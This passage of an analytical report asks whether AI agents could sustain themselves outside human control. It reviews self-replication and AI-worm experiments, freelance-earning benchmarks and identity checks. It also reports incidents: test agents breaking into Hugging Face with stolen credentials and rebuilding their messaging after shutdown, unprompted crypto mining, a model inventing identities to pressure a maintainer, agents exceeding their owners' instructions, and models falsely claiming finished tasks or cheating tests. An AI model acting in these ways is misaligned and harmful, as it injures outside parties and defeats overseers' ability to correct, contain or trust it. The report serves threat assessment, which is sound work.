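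None of the posts on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces new RepliBench scores. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a related test from September 2026, in which OpenAI's model created fake identities during a simulated cybersecurity exercise, although its task didn't call for attacks on outsiders. This suggests that a model may invent people when that helps it finish a job, but it doesn't show whether the identities would have fooled anyone, because another language model simulated the outside world.

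### Copying onto machines that somebody else supplies

Other researchers have tested whether a model can copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a March 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, given direct access to the destination machine, copied itself in 70% of attempts. *SOCK* (2025) tested self-replication in eight leading models in a controlled command-line environment, and they completed 26 of 40 combinations of model and task.

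*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested agents without direct access to a second machine. An agent had to break into the machine, install a model there and get it to answer questions. The table shows some results for the first target machine. The Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers, so they couldn't copy their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead.

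| Model | Runs | Refusals | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

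Refusals greatly reduce the figures in the last column, but they would offer little protection against an operation that held its own weights, because further training can remove them. The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one, and it runs on a single processor that costs 1 to 2 dollars an hour. An agent would therefore need far fewer processors for this job than the 24 in this report's earlier examples.

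The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started the smaller Qwen model on the first and gave it one instruction. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy could have continued.

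That run shows a chain is possible, but not that chains usually succeed. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate excluding refusals was 19% on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If the outcomes were independent and a chain had one try at each machine, about one in a thousand chains would get through all three.

The researchers had also done much of the work a real operation would have to do. They supplied machines with suitable processors, left an easily exploited weakness in each one and told the agent where to look. The machines had no defensive software, and they stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, finding reachable, vulnerable servers with good enough processors is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

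Copying speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant. The persistence condition described earlier requires new copies to start faster than people shut down the old ones. Copying is easily fast enough for this, so the rate of growth would depend on how often the agent found another suitable machine.

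An agent that rents its model can install an open-weight model as its successor, as Claude and GPT did in this study, but the successor may be less capable. On hacking tasks, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, so the loss of capability is real but perhaps not large.

The agent might instead try to train a successor with the same knowledge. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried this with one of the smallest pre-trained models, Qwen3-0.6B. Training took billions of tokens and days of processor time, and the successor acquired only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze concludes that this method still takes too much computation for a large model to reproduce itself.

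Hintze also thinks that the covert spread of a current model would be easy to detect, because these models need so much hardware. This is a judgement, not an experimental finding. It is persuasive for a model that needs 24 processors, but less so for one that fits on a single processor in somebody else's data centre.

### Worms that steal their computing power

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A worm that runs its own AI model on the machines it infects needs no cloud account, payment or name, so it avoids most of the chokepoints in this report. The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 is the best evidence of how well this could work.

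Researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and connected devices. On average, it gained full control of 23 machines and put working copies of itself on 20 of them, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended, because it could read the published warnings. Software updates therefore help against it only if they arrive quickly.

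Most machines in such a network can't run a language model. Five of the 33 counted as having a suitable graphics processor, and copies of the worm on the others sent their queries to a machine that had one. The main experiment partly simulated this, because the researchers owned too few processors and served every copy from a shared pool. They separately tested whether the worm could set up its own working model on a new processor, and it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. If the worm infected machines with graphics processors as often as the rest, it would reach about three of the five, and its copies elsewhere would depend on those few machines for a language model.

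The worm often failed on its first try. In issue 467 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark multiplies the success rates of the separate stages and gets about 37% for a complete attack on one machine. But another copy could try again later, and three independent tries at 37% give a 75% chance of at least one success. The worm used stolen processors, so the attempts required no payment for computing, and nobody in the test was there to respond to the failures.

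This would be harder on a real network, because every machine in the test had at least one weakness, could reach every other machine, and had no antivirus software or active firewall. The researchers also deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that an AI worm can adapt than that it can operate undetected. It adds that dividing up a network, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords would still stop the worm from spreading.

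The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because its model had to process hundreds of queries for each target. Older worms that repeat one fixed attack can spread much faster. Defenders would have days to react, though faster models and processors would shorten that time.

The test also had no rival thieves and no owners who would notice a slow server and wipe it, though critics of the rogue-agent scenario expect both. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies could infect a cleaned machine again. That works only if the owner removed the worm without fixing the weakness that let it in.

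### Earning more than the work costs

An operation that doesn't steal its computing power has to pay for it. The best test of whether agents can do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects mentioned earlier. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created it. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version.

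The best score on the *Remote Labor Index* rose from 2.5% in the first report to 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how an agent's earnings would compare with its spending, which the index doesn't report. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the combined value of the projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety capped each agent's spending at $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. The table assumes that an agent is paid in full for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, and that it does equally well on cheap and expensive projects.

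| Model | Projects completed acceptably | Expected pay per project | Spending cap per project |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

An agent that always spent up to the cap would at best break even. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose caps that most projects wouldn't reach, so any of the three might make a profit. But a few expensive projects raise the average value, and Scale gives a median of $200. An agent that took only $200 jobs and spent $150 on each would need to succeed on 75% of them to break even.

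An agent could earn more by taking only the jobs it does well, but it would have to tell good work from bad, and current agents are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the finished files and inspected them as a client would. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 8.3%. GPT-5.5 once delivered a good-looking picture of a room that came from an image generator, not from the 3D model the client had ordered. The judge could miss such a fake unless it opened and checked the 3D project.

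These failures would also have worse consequences for an agent in a real market than in the test. Suppose an operation produced work as good as Fable 5's on its own 24 processors, which cost $1,440 a day. It would need about 15 average projects a day to cover that cost, and about 13 of the 15 clients would have reason to reject the work. A freelance platform might well close an account with that record, and the agent would then need another identity to open a new one.

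Each project in the test also comes with a clear brief, so the agent doesn't have to find clients, bid against other freelancers or deal with a client who changes the order halfway through. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cites these well-defined, largely self-contained tasks as the reason to doubt that high scores would mean full automation of such jobs. On the other hand, the index sets a professional standard across many fields, whereas a rogue AI operation could specialise in coding or translation, or offer mediocre work at a very low price.

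### Why a pass on a mock check overstates access

A mock identity check like the one in RepliBench tests whether an agent can produce a convincing picture. A bank can also check whether the person exists, for example by comparing an identity number with official records, requesting a live video call, or noticing that the address belongs to somebody else. An agent could therefore pass every version of the RepliBench task and still be refused a bank account.

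Real checks may also continue after the account opens. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing the first check and a 90% chance of passing each monthly review after that. Its chance of still having the account after six months would be only 48%. A test that ends when the agent submits its documents would record a 90% success rate.

Another difference is that each RepliBench attempt starts afresh, whereas a company can keep records of failed attempts. If an agent submits ten invented identity cards from the same device, or with the same background in each photograph, the company may reject the tenth because it matches the first nine. A fraud team could also search for older accounts with the same features. Through this kind of linkage, described earlier, the operation could lose existing accounts because of a failed attempt.

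The tests are also short. The worm ran for a week, the chain of copies took less than three hours, and agents on the Remote Labor Index had up to a day for each project. At the 5% daily risk of takedown assumed earlier, a copy has a 70% chance of surviving a week but only a 1% chance of surviving 90 days, so a week-long trial could make it look much more durable than it is. None of the tests include police or investigators, who may need months to build a case.

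Researchers have good reason not to make the tests fully realistic. During a cybersecurity test, AISI's agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions that followed, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run. These make it less likely that AISI will test agents on real banks or hosting companies. Some models also seem to notice when a service is fake. In the RepliBench trials, AISI saw models refuse to complete a task after noticing that the environment was simulated.

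### Why an old failure understates current ability

The complete failure on the mock identity check dates from early 2025 and depended heavily on how well models could make images. AISI noted at the time that better image generators had come out since its trials, and it expected scores on this task to improve substantially. The result is therefore poor evidence of what agents can do in December 2026. On the hacking and copying test, Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart.

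An agent's score also depends on the software around the model and on how much computing power it can use. Guan and colleagues tested a model that fits on a single processor, a kind that earlier evaluators had judged too weak to be a serious hacking threat. It did much better when they gave it organised notes, specialised tools and relevant technical information. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed which tasks agents could solve. An operation with enough money could give its agents more computing power than an evaluator with a fixed budget could.

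Models sometimes fail tasks they are able to do. In the RepliBench trials, they sometimes claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. An agent built from an open-weight model might carry out those steps after further training. Test results can also overstate ability. AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, so models may have passed some of them by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

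A test that requires an agent to work alone also leaves out the easiest way past many identity checks, which is to pay a person. Black and colleagues thought human help might be enough to make replication possible even if the models didn't improve. An agent that can't forge a passport could offer somebody money to open an account. None of these tests measured whether it could find such a person, keep paying them and avoid exposure when they talked to the police.

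## What agents at large have done so far

By December 2026, AI agents had broken into a company's servers, mined cryptocurrency without permission and invented people to put pressure on a stranger. In each case, somebody other than the agent paid for its model. Nobody has publicly confirmed a rogue AI operation in the sense used here, and in September 2026 Hyperdimensional still wrote about self-supporting agents in the future tense.

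The table sets out four cases by what the agent needed from outside and how it got it.

| Case | What the agent needed | How it got it | Who paid for its model | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internet access, accounts, storage | Software flaws and login details that people had left exposed | OpenAI | Hugging Face stopped them on its servers, and OpenAI shut down the models |
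| Alibaba's ROME, 2025 | Processors for mining | Used the company's own | Alibaba | Firewall alerts brought in the staff |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test, July 2026 | Names | Invented them | The testers | A human refused its code, and GitHub disabled the accounts |
| Criminal hijacking tool, 2026 | A model to run on | Other people's exposed AI servers | The servers' owners | Unknown |

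### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. During the test, agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass. The models' weights never left OpenAI's computers, but the agents needed accounts that could write to Hugging Face, somewhere to store files, and a machine to send traffic through.

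The agents used credentials and services that people had carelessly left exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on 10 July. It posted them on a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, where other agents could get them. The agents stored stolen credentials and tools in an account at a second company. The account owner's credentials had also been public. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and sent traffic through it. The Decoder reports that the incident affected four accounts on four services, two of them with read-only access.

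A know-your-customer check at sign-up would not have helped, because the accounts belonged to real customers. To catch the agents, a supplier would have had to notice that an existing customer had started behaving oddly. The agents paid nothing, and any bill would have gone to the account holder.

But these accounts were mainly useful for storing files and relaying messages, and running a large model takes much more than that. Hyperdimensional points out that the agents did not copy their weights or try to get replacement computing power, as they would have if they had been trying to survive a shutdown. They came closest to renting a server in May, when an agent in an unrelated test used a stranger's exposed credentials to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service.

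The agents did take control of much larger machines by hacking into them. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters. The first machines they reached process datasets and probably could not have run a leading model. But an agent that had a copy of its weights and gained access to better hardware would not have needed a hosting company to accept its payment.

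The agents also recovered quickly when OpenAI disrupted them. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took offline the software server that held their first message board, though the staff leading the response did not yet understand what the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board out of folder names on another server. For comparison, the booters that the FBI seized in May 2023 took a median of 42 hours to come back. The agents' recovery was somewhat easier, since they needed no new supplier and OpenAI was still running them. One of the models had also been trained while the first board existed, which may explain why it looked for another.

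Even OpenAI, which owned the hardware, had difficulty cleaning up. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages. It reported the family of models shut down by 23 July, then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

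The agents reused one storage account, which helped to identify them. Hugging Face had already found and stopped the activity on its own servers, as OpenAI acknowledged, but did not know who was behind it. When the two companies compared their findings on 20 July, they saw the same stolen credentials, the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in both investigations. This is the kind of linkage described earlier. If the agents had used a separate account for each stage, the companies might have needed longer to make the connection.

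### Mining on Alibaba's servers

An Alibaba agent appears to have mined cryptocurrency, which turns computing power into money without a bank or a client. The Chinese company was training the agent, ROME, to carry out long programming tasks when its cloud division's firewall reported a burst of security violations. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, says the alerts came from the training servers and included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, though nobody had told the agent to do either.

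The story spread in March 2026 along with a claim about ROME's motive. According to Currency's *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026), ROME had concluded that more computing power meant better results, so it acquired more. That is hard to reconcile with the mining, which would have left ROME with less computing power for its tasks unless it spent the coins on more, and nobody has reported that it did. Training by trial and error can produce odd behaviour without any plan.

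Mining is also a poor way to earn money from AI hardware. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes how bitcoin miners have signed contracts worth more than $70 billion to supply power and buildings for AI and similar computing, because this earns far more per megawatt than mining does. An agent with spare AI processors would make more by renting them out, but it would need a customer, whereas it could mine with only a wallet.

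Alibaba supplied the processors and the electricity, so the agent never had to deal with an outside supplier. Ordinary network monitoring caught the agent. Cloud companies also sell this kind of monitoring to their customers, and a company without it might have learned of the mining from its electricity bill.

### Invented people in a UK government test

In tests in early 2025, AI agents had the most trouble supplying an identity, and every model failed a mock identity check. In July 2026, while AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's statement, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, the agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused.

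This was the most serious of 19 attempted attacks by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. AISI urged caution in interpreting the results because its design choices had encouraged the behaviour. Anthropic told reporters that the test conditions did not represent any of its released models. Even so, tbreak quotes AISI as saying that it had never seen deception this severe aimed at a real person without prompting.

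The agent did not have to pass anything like a bank's identity check to use these names. An account on GitHub, where programmers share code, is free and requires little more than a working email address. The agent also gained little from the names. A stranger with a new account and no record has little influence over a careful maintainer, and several such strangers agreeing with one another may only look suspicious. GitHub disabled the accounts under its usual policies.

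A more patient approach might have worked better. In a campaign discovered in 2024, somebody using an invented name spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while other accounts complained that its maintainer was too slow. The maintainer eventually shared control, and the newcomer added a backdoor. The attacker was presumably human, but an agent that could pay its bills for two years could try the same thing on many projects at once. The main drawback would be the wait before any attempt succeeded.

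### Criminals who hijack AI models

A criminal tool reported in October 2026 searched for an AI model to run on. Over the summer, it connected to a decoy that the security company Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service, and sent the decoy its full instructions. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was instructed to scan for targets, break in, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency miners, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

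Humans were behind the operation. Symantec's researchers, quoted in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), refer throughout to operators who wrote the instructions and sent them to the decoy, expecting a live model. Part of the instructions cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator and treated any refusal as a betrayal, which would be of no use to an operation with nobody in charge. The operators were willing to leave the tool alone for 100,000 steps, but they could still decide what it was for and presumably keep what it earned.

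Nobody has published evidence of how well it worked. The decoy recorded the instructions but never carried them out, so Symantec saw only what the operators were trying to do. The researchers added that the techniques were already known, and that the change was combining them in one tool that chose its own next step.

Symantec gives three reasons for using a stranger's model to run an attack. The victim pays for the computing, the operators stay anonymous, and no provider can ban their account. Each advantage avoids one of the three ways a chokepoint can work, which are raising the price, leaving evidence and refusing service. Criminals who could have signed up for an AI account, with identity papers if necessary, went to some trouble to avoid having one. Provider accounts are therefore a real constraint on people who want to misuse a model, although people can get around it while so many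 servers are open.

A day after the first request, the decoy received another from a different address. It contained a script that installed software for mining Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. Markovic reports that the script seemed to be written for servers that manage cameras. These servers are too weak to run a capable model, but a rogue AI operation might use them to mine coins, and with enough servers the coins could pay for a model elsewhere.

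Other hijackers also appear to have been human. In March 2026, Zenity Labs saw somebody connect to one of its decoys from a desktop chat program and give it 150 hacking tools, which suggests a person at a keyboard. In June, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Symantec's decoy received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from people or programs looking for open models or trying stolen keys. A rogue AI operation would have to compete with all of them for free access.

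### Agents that people release on purpose

Most agents that act in the world do so through their owner's accounts. Currency reports that a columnist asked an assistant to find cheap eggs, and it bought them without his approval and charged him $31. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a man in Australia who asked his assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's place. Both agents went beyond their instructions, but each had an owner whom the shop or the gym could identify.

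Truth Terminal is the best-known agent with money of its own. Andy Ayrey, a developer from New Zealand, gave the chatbot an account on X in 2024. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In the autumn it began promoting a joke cryptocurrency that someone else had created, and the coins people had sent it were soon worth more than $1 million. At $1 an hour, that would pay to run a model for over a century. But the money came from gifts and speculation, and Ayrey controlled the agent's accounts and wallet, so it had a human sponsor throughout. The case is evidence that an agent can attract far more money than it needs, at least once and during a craze.

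Agents have earned much less from honest work. The blogging agent described earlier made about $200 in a week, enough to pay for a cheap model if it had no other costs. Currency mentions an agent built on OpenClaw that had only loose instructions from its user and found a job, unasked, on a platform for AI workers. The user had supplied the computer and the model account, so any wages came on top of a subsidy. To count as self-supporting, an agent would have to pay for both and keep working after its user stopped supporting it.

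On some platforms, agents hire people for errands, such as receiving a parcel. The agent would still need a way to pay, and the platform would have a record of the payment and the name of the person who did the errand. To keep rogue agents out, a platform could ask each agent to name a responsible owner, as Ball proposes, though that owner might be another hired person.

Paying is getting easier for agents. In September 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the web company Cloudflare launched x402, a system that builds payment into an ordinary web request. An agent requests something, the website quotes a price, and the agent pays from its wallet and receives the goods at once, without needing an account with the seller. Currency puts the total at more than 100 million payments by the end of 2025, an average of over 800,000 a day. The number of agents could still be quite small, because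 a single program buying data a page at a time could make thousands of payments.

The total also does not separate payers that had an owner from those that had none. Wu reports that most AI agents on blockchains work within limits that somebody has set, such as a maximum spend or a list of approved actions. That person can usually change the limits or take the money back. The hard cases for the law are agents that anonymous developers run on decentralised systems, and Wu considers it unresolved who would be responsible for what those agents do.

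In an experiment that Wu cites, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, gave 36 language models 9,000 decisions about money without suggesting a currency. The models chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases and bitcoin for long-term savings in 79%. An operation that followed this pattern would keep most of its long-term savings in bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. The choices were hypothetical, though, and models may choose differently when bitcoin's price falls.

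An agent with money may find it harder to rent processors than the advertising suggests. Wu looked at several of the decentralised markets for processors mentioned earlier. One lists 327,000 devices, but only 2,000 to 7,000 (about 1 to 2%) are active on a typical day. Another took in roughly $1 million in the first quarter of 2025. An operation renting 24 processors at the rate used earlier would have spent about $130,000 in that quarter, or 13% of the network's revenue, so someone there would probably have wanted to know who the customer was.

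### Whether the chokepoints have worked

There may be no confirmed operation because suppliers' checks and prices have kept agents from supporting themselves, or because no agent capable of it has tried. If the first were the main reason, some of these incidents would probably include an agent that tried to rent a server or open a bank account and was turned away, but none does. GitHub closed some accounts, but only after an agent had opened and used them. The agents at OpenAI and Alibaba used computing power they already had, so they did not need to rent more.

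The second explanation fits these cases better. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes two experts who thought talk of agents going rogue was misplaced. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said OpenAI's agents did what their training had rewarded and that the test environment was badly secured. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on negligence. If they are right, the agents were trying to finish a task and had no reason to operate independently afterwards.

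This is reassuring only while tasks are short. Hyperdimensional argues that any capable agent with a distant goal has reason to protect its computing power and money, since losing either would make the goal harder to reach. The OpenAI model behind most of the break-in had been trained to be unusually persistent, and its agents created lasting accounts and built a tool for controlling other people's machines. They did this for a test that would soon be over. The same behavior in an agent with a goal that took years would look much more like the beginning of a rogue AI operation.

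People may well try first. Those who told Ball that they meant to release self-supporting agents had various motives, and some saw it as performance art. An artist would presumably want an audience, so the lack of any announced success suggests that these people have not tried yet, or have tried and found it harder than they expected. The second possibility would be the best evidence so far that the chokepoints work.

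Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, so his forecast will be testable between March and September 2027. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that this was unlikely anytime soon. He said he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a model could copy itself to other systems. A small model has done this in the laboratory, copying itself through a chain of rented machines. Thickstun's other objection still applies to the largest models, which need data centres that few places have.

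The lack of reported successes is also weaker evidence of difficulty if few agents have tried. If ten capable agents had tried independently and all had failed, it would be hard to believe that each had more than about a 26% chance of success, because even at that rate all ten would fail only 5% of the time. If none has tried, the lack of reported successes is compatible with any chance of success.

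The calculation assumes that people would notice any success. If they noticed only half of all successes, the ten attempts would rule out only success rates above about 52%. If they noticed only a quarter, the attempts would rule out almost nothing, because even if all ten agents were running now, there would be a 6% chance that nobody had found any of them.

Experience so far suggests that rogue agents are difficult to notice. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, although they were running on its own computers. On 17 July, its staff had asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. When Anthropic checked its records for cases of Claude reaching the real internet during tests, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. A second scan found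 the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. Anthropic could run these scans because it had the transcripts, but no AI company would have transcripts from an agent running an open-weight model on a rented machine.

Hugging Face found the intruders because they were attacking it. If an agent translated documents under an invented name, its customers would have no reason to call the police. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, described to Ortutay two ways an agent could run beyond its developer's reach. It could pay for its own computing, or the people paying might not know it was there. Criminals already use the second method when they hijack exposed models. The first would attract even less attention, because the host would be paid on time.

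A larger operation would be harder to hide. An agent making one payment a minute would account for well under 1% of daily traffic on x402, and a cheap model would barely show in a host's accounts. Hundreds of copies of a large model would give suppliers, customers and tax authorities far more chances to ask questions. The absence of any confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence against a large operation but rather weak evidence against a small one.
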